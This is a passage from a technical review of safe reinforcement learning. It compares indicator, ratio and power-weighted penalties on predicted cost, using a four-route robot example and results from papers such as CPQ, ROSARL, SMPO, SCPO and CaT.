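| 10 | 0.11 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 4.46 |
| 500 | 151 | 303 |

The top row applies to CPQ, which cancels the reward at the unsafe action itself, without waiting for the violation. The penalty there must exceed −r_min, so a penalty of zero is enough if every reward is positive. If the lowest reward is exactly zero, a safe action can at worst tie with an unsafe one under a zero penalty. In the lower rows, the required penalty grows exponentially with H, because the agent collects its reward early while discounting shrinks a late penalty.

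The assumption suits crashes and falls, which follow soon after the mistake, but not a cost budget that an agent uses up over a whole episode, since no single step makes the overrun inevitable.

Thomas and colleagues turned the formula into an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings, uses it to simulate ten steps ahead, and updates the penalty from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. On four simulated robots that had to run without falling over or, in one case, hitting their head on the ground, it achieved competitive rewards with fewer violations than several algorithms that don't learn a model. If the true H is more than ten steps, the penalty may be too small.

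Tao and colleagues use the same bound offline, with a reward critic that keeps the average Q_r of unsafe and unfamiliar actions below r_max − (r_max − r_min)/γ^H. This misapplies the bound, which is a reward per step in the original derivation, whereas Q_r is a sum over many steps. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, with γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the threshold is about −1.1, but a safe action can have a Q_r of −100. The threshold does put safe actions first when rewards are non-negative, but in that case a threshold of zero would nearly work too.

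Their experiments still show that looking ahead helps. When they labelled recorded actions as unsafe only if a violation was one step away, the agent broke the limit on all three tasks, with costs between 2.40 and 4.50. Looking 14 steps ahead brought these costs below 0.5. At 32 steps the costs were almost zero, but on AntVelocity the reward had fallen from 0.83 to 0.

### ROSARL's smallest sufficient penalty

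Nangue Tasse and colleagues consider a penalty that the agent pays once, when an unsafe state ends the episode. Unlike Thomas and colleagues, they allow for chance and don't discount. A safe policy in their sense is one that makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible. They prove that the best policy is safe if the reward for an unsafe ending is below

min( r_min, (r_min − r_max) × diameter / controllability )

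The diameter is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all states and all policies that are sure to finish. The controllability measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of ending safely. It is 1 if nothing is random and approaches 0 as the outcome depends more on chance. An agent can gain at most r_max − r_min per step by running into danger, over the length of the episode. If caution lowers the probability of an accident by only 0.1, it avoids a tenth of the penalty on average, so the penalty has to be ten times as large as when nothing is random.

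The two formulas agree in the simplest case. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 0, the diameter is 100 steps and nothing is random. ROSARL's penalty is 100. Thomas and colleagues' formula, with γ = 0.99 and H = 0, gives a penalty of 1 per step, which adds up to 100 over an infinite discounted future. Their total rises to 273 if H = 100, because the penalty comes late, and ROSARL's penalty rises to 200 if the controllability is one half.

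Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any milder penalty makes the best policy unsafe, whatever the task. This is too strong. If routes C and D count as unsafe endings and the controllability is taken as 1, then with rewards from 20 to 120 and a diameter of 1, the formula gives −100. (Read literally, their definition gives a controllability of 0 whenever two policies are equally safe, as A and B are.) Yet B is the best route even if C and D are worth 0, or any other value below 60. The formula gives a penalty that works for every task with the same range of rewards, but a particular task may need a much milder one. After 130 is subtracted from every reward, the formula gives −110, which works where 0 failed.

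An agent can't easily measure its environment's diameter or controllability, so ROSARL estimates the penalty from the gap between the lowest and highest state values, which doesn't account for controllability. In stochastic environments, the penalty grows after accidents, as the agent's value estimates fall.

Larger penalties slowed learning when Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried sizes from 0 to 5 in a small grid world where the agent has to avoid lava and sometimes slips. The best size also varies between tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) trains a separate critic for the penalty that an agent receives when a safeguard corrects its action. On a pendulum every penalty size worked, on a quadrotor only the larger ones did, and on a navigation task a small one was best. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs its penalty baseline with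 two sizes, subtracting either 1 or 1,000 from the reward whenever the next state is unsafe.

### Filtering actions, and what to do when none passes

An agent can avoid the question of how large a penalty should be by discarding unsafe actions instead of scoring them. Hu and colleagues' agent does this each time it acts. Its policy, a Transformer network, predicts the next action from recent history and from targets for reward and cost. The policy proposes several actions, each based on a slightly different reward target. The agent discards those whose Q_c exceeds the remaining budget, which is the limit minus the cost incurred so far, and takes the one with the highest Q_r from the rest.

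On the four routes, this filter picks B. It still picks B after 130 is subtracted, because it excludes C and D from the comparison, so it doesn't need non-negative rewards. On HopperVelocity, choosing among several proposals this way raised the reward from 0.69 to 0.88 and lowered the cost from 0.51 to 0.45. It made little difference on a driving task.

A filter tends to keep the agent close to the limit. In the navigation task from *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal, so the best safe action is on the edge of the safe set. A small error in the predicted cost is enough to let an unsafe action through.

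The filter can also reject every action. Suppose the robot reaches the junction with a remaining budget of 1, which is less than the cost of any of the four routes. CPQ scores all four as zero, so training does not favour A over D. A robot that picked at random would incur a mean cost of 13.

The simplest fallback is to take the action with the lowest Q_c, which here is A, with a cost of 2. Recovery RL, one of the algorithms Thomas and colleagues used for comparison, switches to a separate recovery policy when a critic predicts a violation.

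A fallback also matters early in training, when an unsafe policy can make every action fail the test. If the fallback lowers cost, the agent can work towards a policy under which some actions pass. CPQ can get stuck because its policy objective doesn't reward lowering cost until some action passes.

### Capping reward instead of cancelling it

Rao and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing step with a cap. Their unified Bellman operator, from October 2026, doesn't use an indicator, but it has a similar purpose: an unsafe action can't make up for its danger with reward. Leaving out the hostile disturbances that it also handles, the operator is

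Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min(r, g) + γ min( r + E[max Q(s′, a′)], Q_safe(s, a) )

Here g is a safety margin, positive in acceptable states and negative after a failure, and Q_safe is roughly the lowest margin the current policy will reach from now on. When Q_safe is higher than the expected reward, the cap has no effect. If the action leads to failure, Q_safe is negative, and so is the capped value.

The margin's scale must be large enough. The operator is based on the worst moment rather than total cost, but the four routes can show the effect if we substitute K × (10 − Q_c) for Q_safe and score each route by the smaller of that and Q_r. With K = 100, the scores are 20, 60, −100 and −2,000, and the robot picks B. With K = 10, the cap cuts B's score to 10, so the robot picks A. B wins only if K is above 20. Unlike CPQ's zeros, these scores also rank the unsafe routes, so the robot could still choose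 sensibly if every route were unsafe.

For problems small enough to store every value in a table, Rao and colleagues prove that learning converges to the best policy among those that are safe at all times. They assume that rewards are non-negative, that learning comes close enough to a set of safe value functions, and that K is at least

(2 − γ) r_max / ((1 − γ) δ)

where δ is the smallest unscaled safety value that a safe policy can have. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, this is 101/δ. If safe policies can come arbitrarily close to failure, δ is zero and no finite K guarantees the best policy.

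Rao and colleagues tested a neural-network version on 11 tasks with simulated robots under hostile disturbances, with five training seeds and 300 test runs for each. Its mean cost never exceeded 0.03. A safety filter that steps in only when a violation is near also had low costs, at most 0.35, but it earned less reward on ten of the 11 tasks. On Hopper, the filter earned 1,170 and the neural-network version earned 3,267. Rao and colleagues argue that such filters act too late and make the robot jitter, because the task policy keeps pushing towards the boundary.

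The neural version loses the strict guarantee and needs a continuous measure of how close the agent is to failure, which is often hard to define outside a simulator. Somebody again has to choose K. Rao and colleagues recommend setting it as high as practical, but warn that a large K can make training numerically unstable.

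## Ratio penalties: scaling reward by predicted cost

A ratio penalty scales an action's reward by an amount that changes gradually with predicted cost, whereas an indicator penalty either keeps the reward or removes it entirely. The term "ratio penalty" has no single agreed formula. It can mean dividing reward by cost, shrinking reward in proportion to how far cost exceeds the limit, or multiplying reward by a smooth weight that falls as cost approaches the limit. These formulas lead to different choices among the four routes, and dividing reward by cost ignores the limit.

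### Reward per unit of cost

The simplest version is

score(s, a) = Q_r(s, a) / Q_c(s, a)

Route A scores 10, B 6.7, C 6.8 and D 4. The robot takes A, the most cautious route, and would do so whether the limit d were 10 or 1,000, because the formula doesn't include d. C also ranks above B, although C exceeds the limit.

Ratio objectives are well established where the cost is a resource such as time or energy. *Optimal Nudging* (Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson, 2015) gives the example of a game that pays $1 for a win and takes $1 for a loss. A cautious strategy always wins but needs 100 moves, so it earns one cent per move. A hasty strategy wins only 60% of its games but finishes in 10 moves on average, so it earns two cents per move, or twice as much over a day of play.

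The ratio is the right measure there because the player can use the saved moves in another game. It would also be right for the robot if the limit covered many trips. With a total budget of 90, the robot could make 45 trips on route A and earn 900, or ten trips on route B and earn 600. But the robot makes only one trip per episode, so it gains nothing from the 8 units of budget that route A leaves unused.

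In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Surveillance Tasks*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2024) maximise the long-run ratio of reward to cost, which they call efficiency. For example, a cleaning robot should collect as much rubbish as possible per unit of energy. They warn that a system can be highly efficient while doing nothing useful, so they also require it to keep returning to a set of target states. Their method finds the most efficient policy and mixes in a small amount of another policy that visits every state. Making that amount small enough keeps the loss of efficiency below any chosen limit.

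### Why the ratio amounts to a linear penalty

Maximising reward per unit of cost gives the same policy as a linear penalty at a particular price. Let J_r and J_c be a policy's expected total reward and cost, suppose that J_c is positive for every policy, and let ρ* be the highest ratio that any policy achieves. Every policy then satisfies

J_r / J_c ≤ ρ*

Multiplying both sides by J_c, which is positive, gives

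J_r − ρ*J_c ≤ 0

The two sides are equal only for policies whose ratio is ρ*. The maximum of J_r − ρ*J_c is therefore zero, and the policies that reach it are exactly those with the best ratio. Uribe Muriel and colleagues prove this by contradiction and credit the result to a 1962 paper by Charnes and Cooper.

For the robot, ρ* is 10, and the penalised scores are 0 for A, −30 for B, −35 for C and −180 for D. A ranks first, as it does for any penalty weight above about 6.1. The equivalence covers only the best policy, since the penalised score ranks B above C and the ratio does not. But it explains why the ratio favours a low-cost policy: the weight on cost is the highest reward-to-cost ratio available, whereas a Lagrange multiplier is set from the cost limit.

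The agent doesn't know ρ*, but it can find it by solving a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems. It starts with a trial value of 0, at which D is best. D's ratio is 4, so the next trial value is 4. C is now best, with a ratio of 6.8, and at 6.8 A is best, with a ratio of 10. At 10 the highest score is zero, so the search ends. Uribe Muriel and colleagues instead choose each trial value to narrow the range that could contain ρ* as much as possible in the worst case, so the number of problems to solve grows only logarithmically with the precision required. On a task of admitting customers to ten servers, their method did about as well as the best of the older algorithms they tested, and its final policy was wrong in one state.

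The proof concerns the ratio of two averages, which differs from the average of the ratios. An equal mixture of A and D has a mean reward of 70 and a mean cost of 16, a ratio of about 4.4, but the average of the two routes' ratios is 7. A program that divides Q_r by Q_c for each action and then averages the results is computing the average of the ratios.

When rewards are negative, the ratio can favour higher cost, which is a worse fault than excessive caution. After subtracting 130 from every reward, as in the earlier test of the indicator, the ratios are −55, −7.8, −5 and −0.33, so D ranks best. Here ρ* is −0.33, so the equivalent linear penalty rewards the robot for each unit of cost.

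### Costs close to zero

Suppose a fifth route has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.01. Its ratio is 100, ten times that of A, so the robot would take it and earn almost no reward. A route with a positive reward and zero cost has an infinite ratio, however small the reward, and the ratio for standing still may be 0/0.

Errors in the cost critic also matter most where cost is low. If the critic underestimates cost by 1, A's ratio is 20 and D's is 4.1. If it overestimates cost by 1, A's ratio is 6.7 and D's is 3.9. A's ratio averages 13.3 across the two errors instead of 10, so even errors that average to zero in Q_c make low-cost actions look better on average than they are. If the critic predicts a cost slightly below zero, which is possible when the network's output is unrestricted, the ratio changes sign.

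The same problem affects training, where the actions that are already safest produce the largest updates. The slope of the ratio with respect to cost is −Q_r/Q_c², which is −5 for A and about −0.13 for D. For an action with a reward of 20 and a cost of 0.1, it is −2,000.

Chen and colleagues avoid division by zero by requiring every action to have a positive cost, and Uribe Muriel and colleagues assume that every policy has an expected cost of at least 1. These assumptions are natural for time or fuel, but in safe reinforcement learning most steps should cost nothing. *Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives* (von Essen and Jobstmann, 2011) allows zero costs and adds 1 to the denominator. Its ratio is taken over an infinite run, so the added 1 makes no difference in the limit if the total in the denominator grows without bound.

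With a finite Q_c, the added constant does affect the robot's choice. The robot chooses A if the constant is below about 1.3, C if it is between 1.3 and 20.7, and D if it is larger. The constant is therefore another exchange rate between reward and cost that the designer has to guess. No positive constant makes the robot choose B. The proof above still applies, so maximising Q_r/(Q_c + constant) is equivalent to using a linear penalty, and no linear penalty leads to B.

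### The ratio as a score for finished agents

Some papers report a return-to-cost ratio without training on one. Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, train one network to maximise reward and a second, the regulator, to tone down its actions. The regulator multiplies each component of an action, such as the force on one joint, by a factor between 0 and 1. Its training loss is

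βQ_c − λ log(factor)

summed over the components. The first term favours smaller actions when they lower predicted cost, and the second stops the regulator from shrinking every action to nothing. This assumes that smaller actions are safer, which is reasonable for a robot with a speed limit but not for a car that has to brake. The method aims for zero cost, and nothing in its training divides reward by cost.

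The ratio appears only in the evaluation, as total return divided by the cost accumulated during training. On Walker2d, one version of the method had almost five times the return of the PID version of PPO-Lag and 1/126 of the cost, so it is better by any sensible measure. On Ant, the same version had 41% less return than SRCPO and about 1/36 of the cost. Its return-to-cost ratio is therefore about 21 times as high, but the ratio alone doesn't show the loss of return.

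Dawood and colleagues plot return divided by the logarithm of cost to make the curves easier to read, but this can reverse a ranking. On the four routes, the plain ratio ranks A first and D last, whereas dividing by the natural logarithm ranks D first (35.3), followed by C (31.3), A (28.9) and B (27.3). Neither score includes a cost limit, and an agent that achieved the stated aim of zero cost would have no finite score. Reporting return and cost separately is more informative.

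### Cost relative to the limit

To bring the limit in, we can leave reward alone up to d and shrink it in proportion beyond that:

score(s, a) = min(1, d/Q_c(s, a)) × Q_r(s, a)

This weight is an illustration and not the formula of any particular algorithm. With d = 10, the scores are:

| Action | Q_r | Q_c | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 9 | 1 | 60 |
| C | 75 | 11 | 0.91 | 68.2 |
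| D | 120 | 30 | 0.33 | 40 |

The robot is no longer timid, and it rejects D, but it chooses C. C is 10% over the limit, so it loses about 9% of its reward, but its reward before the penalty is 25% higher than B's. B would be the better choice only if C's cost exceeded 12.5. In general, an action over the limit beats B whenever its reward before the penalty is more than 6 per unit of cost.

The weight works better when applied to the policy's mean reward and mean cost. Always taking C still scores 68.2, but taking C 8/9 of the time and A otherwise has a mean cost of exactly 10, so it keeps its full reward of 68.9 and scores highest. The capped ratio then solves the constrained problem with no penalty weight to choose. This works because going over the limit earns the robot only 6.1 per extra unit of cost, less than the 6.9 per unit it averages at the limit. However, this version also depends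 on where zero lies on the reward scale. If we subtract 30 from every reward, the average at the limit falls to 3.9 per unit and always taking C scores highest again.

### SMPO's exponential weight

*Safety Modulation* introduces Safety Modulated Policy Optimization (SMPO), which makes the weight fall to zero at the limit. It starts from a strict rule: keep the reward if the predicted total cost is within the limit, and otherwise replace it with a large negative number. The total is x, the cost already incurred in the episode plus Q_c. Since this rule jumps at the limit and gives the actor no slope to follow, SMPO approximates it by multiplying each step's reward by

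w(x) = (b^d / (b^d − 1)) × (1 − b^(x − d))

where b is a constant above 1, set to 3 in the main experiments. At x = 0 the second factor is (b^d − 1)/b^d, which cancels the first, so the weight is exactly 1. At x = d the second factor is 1 − 1, so the weight is 0. Above the limit it is negative and grows exponentially.

Treating each route as a single step with no earlier cost, we get these scores for d = 10 and b = 3:

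| Action | Weight | Score | Score with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 0.67 | 40 | 40 |
| C | −2 | −150 | 0 |
| D | about −3.5 billion | about −418 billion | 0 |

The robot takes B, even though B loses a third of its reward while still within the limit. Values like D's would disrupt training, which is partly why SMPO clips Q_c to between 0 and d before computing the weight. As a result, if the agent has incurred no cost so far, x can't exceed d and the weight can't be negative. C and D then both score 0, because the penalty only cancels their reward, as an indicator does. Once the agent has incurred some cost, the weight can be negative. If it has already incurred 3 units, for example, x can reach 13, where the weight is −26.

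The choice of b depends on the units of cost. If we divide all costs and the limit by 10, the problem is the same, but with b = 3 the weight becomes 0.88 for A and 0.16 for B. Their scores are then 17.5 and 9.4, so the robot switches to A. With a limit of 25, as in the experiments, b = 3 keeps the weight close to 1 until the last two or three units before the limit.

The paper's argument covers only positive rewards. A negative reward multiplied by a negative weight is positive, so a step that would normally lose a point earns 26 points at x = 13.

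### A second route for the gradient

Most methods that modify the reward treat the modified reward as a fixed number when they update the policy. SMPO's weight depends on Q_c, and Q_c depends on the policy, so the gradient has two parts. One makes an action more likely in proportion to its weighted reward. The other is

r × w′(x) × ∇Q_c

where w′ is the slope of the weight and ∇Q_c is the direction in which changing the policy raises predicted cost. Since w′ is negative, this part lowers predicted cost wherever the reward is positive. It is strongest near the limit. With d = 10 and b = 3, the slope is about −0.0002 at a cost of 2, −0.37 at 9 and −1.1 at 10. To compute ∇Q_c, SMPO considers only how the policy chooses the next action, and leaves out the effect of policy changes on later steps.

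The loss used to train SMPO's cost critic biases its predictions low. To prevent overestimates, the loss adds 0.1 × Q_c² to the usual squared error, and the prediction that minimises this sum is the target divided by 1.1. A true one-step cost of 11 is therefore predicted as 10, which is exactly the limit. The shrinkage compounds from one target to the next. If the cost is the same at every step and γ = 0.99, a critic that minimised this loss perfectly would predict one eleventh of the true discounted cost. The weight on reward also includes costs already incurred, which may be why the agent still stayed near its limit.

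The experiments used six navigation tasks from Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25 and three runs per task. SMPO's cost settled very close to the limit, and it achieved more reward than PPO-Lag and CPQ on all six tasks. CPO and ordinary PPO sometimes achieved more, but they far exceeded the limit. CPQ was at a disadvantage because it is an offline algorithm that had to be adapted to online training.

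On the two tasks used to test SMPO's components, removing the extra gradient made reward rise much more slowly and vary more between runs. This is the best evidence for making the weight differentiable. SMPO also starts with a cost limit twice the real one and lowers it over 50 epochs, so that the agent can explore more early on. Without this looser early limit, reward was much lower on the harder task, so some of SMPO's advantage does not come from the weight. Among bases of 2, 3 and 4, higher values kept cost closer to the limit and gave slightly lower reward.

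### SCPO: the probability of staying safe

Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, multiply reward by a probability instead of a function of expected cost. Their safety critic estimates P(s, a), the probability that the episode's total cost will stay within the limit if the agent takes action a and then follows its policy. The modified reward is

r × P(s, a)^k

where k controls how harsh the weight is. As k grows, the weight approaches an indicator that keeps reward only when safety is certain.

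The four routes have fixed outcomes, so P is 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D, and the robot picks B. Suppose instead that C's cost of 11 is an average, with a cost of 10 on nine trips in ten and 20 on the tenth. P is then 0.9, and C scores 67.5 with k = 1, 60.8 with k = 2 and 54.7 with k = 3. The robot therefore prefers B only if k is at least 3.

Mhamed and Gu use a three-state example with a choice between a safe action and one that breaks the limit half the time. Their published figures correspond to a reward of 20 for the safe action and 200 for the risky one. Multiplying by P cuts the risky reward to 100, which is still higher than the safe reward. With k = 4, the risky reward falls to 12.5, so the agent chooses the safe action.

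The smaller the risk, the larger k has to be to outweigh the tenfold reward. If the risky action broke the limit only 1% of the time, k would have to be 230. The experiments used values of k from 2 to 5, and at those values a 1% risk removes at most 5% of the reward.

When no policy is completely safe, a very large k can shrink all rewards so close to zero that the agent has nothing to learn from. In another example, the safer action stays within the limit with probability 0.7 and the riskier one with probability 0.5, with the same rewards as before. The agent prefers the riskier action at k = 4 and the safer one at k = 8, but both rewards shrink towards zero as k grows further.

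Another weakness of the power is that it discounts only the rewards that the agent collects while the outcome is still uncertain. Suppose the risky action gives its reward of 200 one step later. If the gamble succeeds, the agent is then in a safe state, where P is 1 and the reward counts in full. If it fails, P is 0 and the reward counts for nothing. The risky action is therefore worth 100 on average whatever the value of k, five times as much as the safe one. This case is a counterexample to Mhamed and Gu's theorem that the best policy is certain to be safe in the limit of large k.

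### Making the weight work in practice

SCPO adds a charge for cost, which gives the full modified reward

r × P^k − β(1 − P^k) × c

When every action is sure to break the limit, P is 0 and only −βc remains, so the agent learns to reduce cost and has a way out of the situation in which CPQ can get stuck. Mhamed and Gu also say that the method becomes a Lagrangian penalty with multiplier β when k = 0, but in their formula P⁰ is 1, so the cost penalty vanishes and only the plain reward remains.

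SCPO also includes the cost incurred so far, as a fraction of the limit, in the agent's state. For example, an episode might have ten steps, a cost limit of 5, and two states, one of which incurs a cost of 1 per step. The agent should stay in the costly state for exactly five steps, but it can't tell when to leave without information about the cost so far. On a running task, an agent with this information settled at a constant speed, whereas one without it sped up and then slowed down.

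Mhamed and Gu tested SCPO with a ball-shaped robot on four tasks from Bullet Safety Gym, using four random seeds. Its cost dropped below the limit sooner and varied less than that of four constrained algorithms. Its final return was similar to theirs on most tasks and much higher on a task where the robot collects blue balls and avoids red ones. On CartSafe, where a random policy almost always breaks the limit, SCPO quickly found a safe policy. But k, β and a constant added to keep rewards non-negative differed between tasks, with β ranging from 0 to 15, so the method requires searching for several settings instead of a good multiplier.

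### When rewards can be negative

SCPO's added constant favours longer episodes, as a constant would with an indicator penalty. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) uses two weights instead. If F is the predicted discounted probability of failure and m is a positive factor, it multiplies non-negative rewards by 1 − mF and negative rewards by mF, so a higher F reduces positive rewards and makes negative rewards more negative.

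However, negative rewards disappear where F is zero, so a penalty for delay would no longer make a safe robot hurry. Honari and colleagues also add a fixed penalty for unsafe states and set its size using Thomas and colleagues' formula. On seven simulated robot tasks, their algorithm had far fewer violations than six other methods and similar or higher returns. The algorithm has no cost budget, so it suits tasks where the aim is to avoid failure altogether.

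Another way to avoid the sign problem is to weight the probability of each action and leave its reward alone. Kwon and colleagues compare two such rules on SafeDarkRoom. One multiplies an action's probability by

exp(−β × predicted cost)

and the other by

exp(−β × predicted cost above the remaining budget)

and both then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. If the robot initially chose all four routes equally often, the first rule with β = 1 would make it take A 99.9% of the time. The second would leave A and B equally likely, at about 42% each, with C at 16% and D close to zero.

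In the experiment, the rule based on the remaining budget had a higher return (0.769 against 0.633) and a slightly lower cost (1.750 against 1.833). Penalising cost that the budget already allows lowered the agent's return without making it safer. When β was lowered to 0.1 at test time, without retraining, the cost rose to only 1.816 under the remaining-budget rule, compared with 2.043 under the other rule.

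## How ratio and indicator penalties differ

The capped ratio weight, min(1, d/Q_c), and the indicator both leave the reward unchanged for actions within the limit, so route A scores 20 and B scores 60 under either penalty. For C and D, which exceed the limit, the indicator removes the whole reward, while the ratio removes a share that depends on the excess.

### The size of a breach and the way back

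C and D both score 0 under the indicator, so it gives an agent no reason to prefer C to D when no permitted action is available. The ratio sensibly ranks C above D, but it also ranks C above B.

Whether the penalty depends on the size of the breach also affects learning. An actor that follows the gradient of its score needs that score to change when the predicted cost changes. The indicator's score is flat on both sides of the limit and jumps at the limit, so lowering the cost from 30 to 25 gains nothing if both are over the limit. An agent that samples actions can still learn from the indicator, but only if some of the sampled actions stay within the limit.

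The ratio does have a slope above the limit, about −6.2 points per unit of cost at C and −1.3 at D, so the incentive to cut cost is weakest where cost exceeds the limit most. Training can even increase cost further. Above the limit the score is d times Q_r/Q_c, so cutting cost by 1% raises the score only if it cuts reward by less than 1%. For example, if driving faster raises a robot's cost from 12 to 24 and its reward from 60 to 150, its score rises from 50 to 62.5, and training pushes it further over the limit.

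Below the limit, neither penalty has any slope. The actor simply pursues reward until its predicted cost reaches d.

### Graded and all-or-nothing scaling on a walking robot

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, tested graded scaling against all-or-nothing scaling directly. Their method, Constraints as Terminations, has no cost critic. Whenever the robot violates a constraint, the program multiplies the reward for that step and all later steps by 1 − δ, where

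δ = p × min(1, violation / largest recent violation)

If the robot violates several constraints at once, only the largest δ counts. The penalty cap p is 1 for constraints that the robot should never violate, such as keeping its knees off the ground, and rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for the rest. The penalties compound over time, so ten steps at δ = 0.25 reduce the later reward to less than 6% of its original value.

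The researchers trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, in simulation to walk at commanded speeds under more than 60 constraints. The table gives averages over four training seeds. The P3O results are from an adapted version of P3O, the hinge method described earlier.

| Method | Reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| All later reward cancelled after any violation | 0 | – |
| p = 1 for every constraint | 0 | – |
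| Adapted P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |

Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that the all-or-nothing version failed because an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so it never receives any reward to learn from. The second row is less clear-cut, because with p = 1 a violation half as large as the recent maximum still leaves half the reward. But with over 60 constraints and the worst one setting δ, an untrained robot probably loses almost all the reward.

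This is strong evidence that all-or-nothing scaling can stop an agent from learning at all when it starts from scratch. It applies less to CPQ, whose original datasets were half safe behaviour, so many actions could pass the test from the start.

With graded scaling, a small violation reduces future reward only slightly, so the best policy will accept one whenever the extra reward is worth more. The robot's choice of C over B is an example. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) explains this drawback and calls some remaining violation "an expected property of the formulation". The paper used the same method to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm under lunar gravity. The trained robot violated the soft constraints for as little as a tenth of the time that an unconstrained one did, and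 never violated a hard constraint.

### Small errors in predicted cost

So far the predicted costs have been correct. The table shows what the robot picks when the critic misjudges one of them.

| Predicted cost | Indicator | Capped ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | B | C |
| B misjudged as 11 | A | C |
| C misjudged as 9.5 | C | C |

In the second row, the indicator penalty cancels B's reward along with C's and D's, so the robot chooses A and earns 20 instead of 60. The ratio penalty only lowers B's score to 54.5, and C still has the highest score, 68.2. In the third row, C appears to be within the limit and scores its full 75 under both penalties. This changes the robot's choice from B to C under the indicator penalty, but the robot had already chosen C under the ratio penalty.

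With accurate critics, the indicator penalty selects the best permitted action, but a critic error slightly larger than 1 in either direction changes its selection. The ratio penalty's selection is stable but breaks the limit.

If each predicted cost instead has its own normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the indicator picks B 71% of the time, C 16% and A 13%. Its mean reward is about 57 and its mean cost is 8.4. The ratio picks C 94% of the time and B otherwise, for a mean reward of about 74 and a mean cost of 10.9. The indicator's mistakes are more frequent, but on average they leave the robot within the limit.

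The effect of an error in the critic's cost estimate depends on how long the error lasts. If the error is new at each training update, the actor learns from the average score. B passes the test 84% of the time, so its average score under the indicator is 50.5, compared with 20 for A and 11.9 for C, and the actor settles on B. It is far more harmful if the critic keeps estimating B's cost at 11 for thousands of updates.

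The indicator penalty also tolerates larger critic errors when the constraint violation is large. It accepts D only if the critic underestimates D's cost by at least 20. Under the ratio penalty, D ranks above C once the critic underestimates D's cost by more than 12.4, which puts the predicted cost below 17.6.

### Rewards below zero

The capped ratio, like the indicator, needs non-negative rewards. If an unsafe action is worth −55, the indicator raises its value to 0. The ratio raises it to −50 if the action's cost is 11 and to −10 if its cost is 55, so a larger breach increases the value more.

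Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the total reward is positive, because many rewards include negative terms for things like power use or jerky movement. These terms shrink whenever the robot violates a constraint. Violations often coincide with high power use, so the power penalty often weakens when power use is high. They write every such term as a bounded, non-negative reward, for example one that is highest when the robot uses little power.

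*SoloParkour* (2024), which applies CaT to a robot that sees through a camera, uses a quicker fix. It adds 0.5 to the reward at every step and replaces any negative total with zero. The drawback is that all steps with a negative total then get the same reward, however bad they were.

Adding a constant to every reward can, as a side effect, change the robot's choice under the ratio penalty, because the penalty takes a percentage of the reward. Adding 100 to all four routes raises B's score to 160 and C's to 159.1, so the robot switches to B. Any constant above 90 causes this switch. Under the indicator penalty, the choice stays the same for any constant that keeps the permitted actions above zero. A designer using a ratio penalty must therefore choose the reward's zero point as well as avoid negative rewards, and raising the baseline makes the penalty stricter.

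### One family of weights

The two penalties are the ends of a single family. Raise the ratio to a power p:

score(s, a) = min(1, d/Q_c(s, a))^p × Q_r(s, a)

Actions within the limit keep their full reward for every p. Above the limit, a larger p removes more.

| p | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 68.2 | 40 | C |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 62.0 | 13.3 | C |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 56.3 | 4.4 | B |
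| 10 | 20 | 60 | 28.9 | 0.0 | B |
| Indicator | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 | B |

B wins once 75 × (10/11)^p is less than 60. Taking logarithms gives

p > ln(75/60) / ln(11/10) ≈ 2.34

At that point C loses 15 points for its excess of 1, the same loss that the hinge produces with a weight of 15. The advantage of p is that it has no units. If a designer doubles every reward, or measures both cost and the limit in a new unit, the hinge needs a new weight, but the value of 2.34 for p still holds.

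However, the required p depends on the size of the breach. If C's cost were 10.1 instead of 11, p would have to exceed 22.4. As the breach shrinks towards zero, the required p grows without bound, so no finite p enforces the limit in every case, whereas the indicator does.

A larger p also gives an actor over the limit a stronger incentive to cut its cost. Cutting cost by 1% raises its score as long as it loses less than about p% of its reward. The fast-driving robot's score rises with speed at p = 1, but at p = 2 it falls from 41.7 to 26.0 as speed increases.

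A mid-range p doesn't remove the problem of misjudged costs. If the critic estimates B's cost at 11, B and C get the same weight, and the robot picks C for its higher reward. The robot falls back to A, as it does with the indicator, only when p exceeds about 13.9. If the critic estimates C's cost at 9.5, the robot picks C for every p, because an action that seems to be within the limit isn't penalised. A more cautious cost estimate or a penalty that starts before the limit would remedy that error. With SMPO's weight, which falls to zero at the limit, the robot would still pick B here, with a score of 40 against 31.7 for C.

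As the power k grows, the weight in SCPO, Mhamed and Gu's algorithm, approaches the same limit. *SoloParkour* similarly reshapes CaT's penalty by taking the square root of each violation. A violation at 1% of the recent maximum then counts as 10%, which moves the penalty closer to all-or-nothing for small violations.

The power weight could also follow a schedule, like CaT's rising p. Training could start with a low power, so that an unsafe agent still has something to learn from, and raise it as the agent improves. The cost critic would then have time to become accurate before the higher powers apply.

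### The Q-Barrier study

Kwon and colleagues compared a soft and a hard rule on the same trained agents. Their method, Q-Barrier, starts from an agent trained with SCARED. At each step, the agent's policy generates candidate actions. Q-Barrier takes the highest of four critics' estimates as each candidate's predicted cost and compares it with the remaining budget.

The soft rule multiplies a candidate's weight by e^(−excess), where the excess is the predicted cost above the budget. The hard rule discards any candidate whose predicted cost is above the budget. If that would discard every candidate, it selects the one with the lowest predicted cost.

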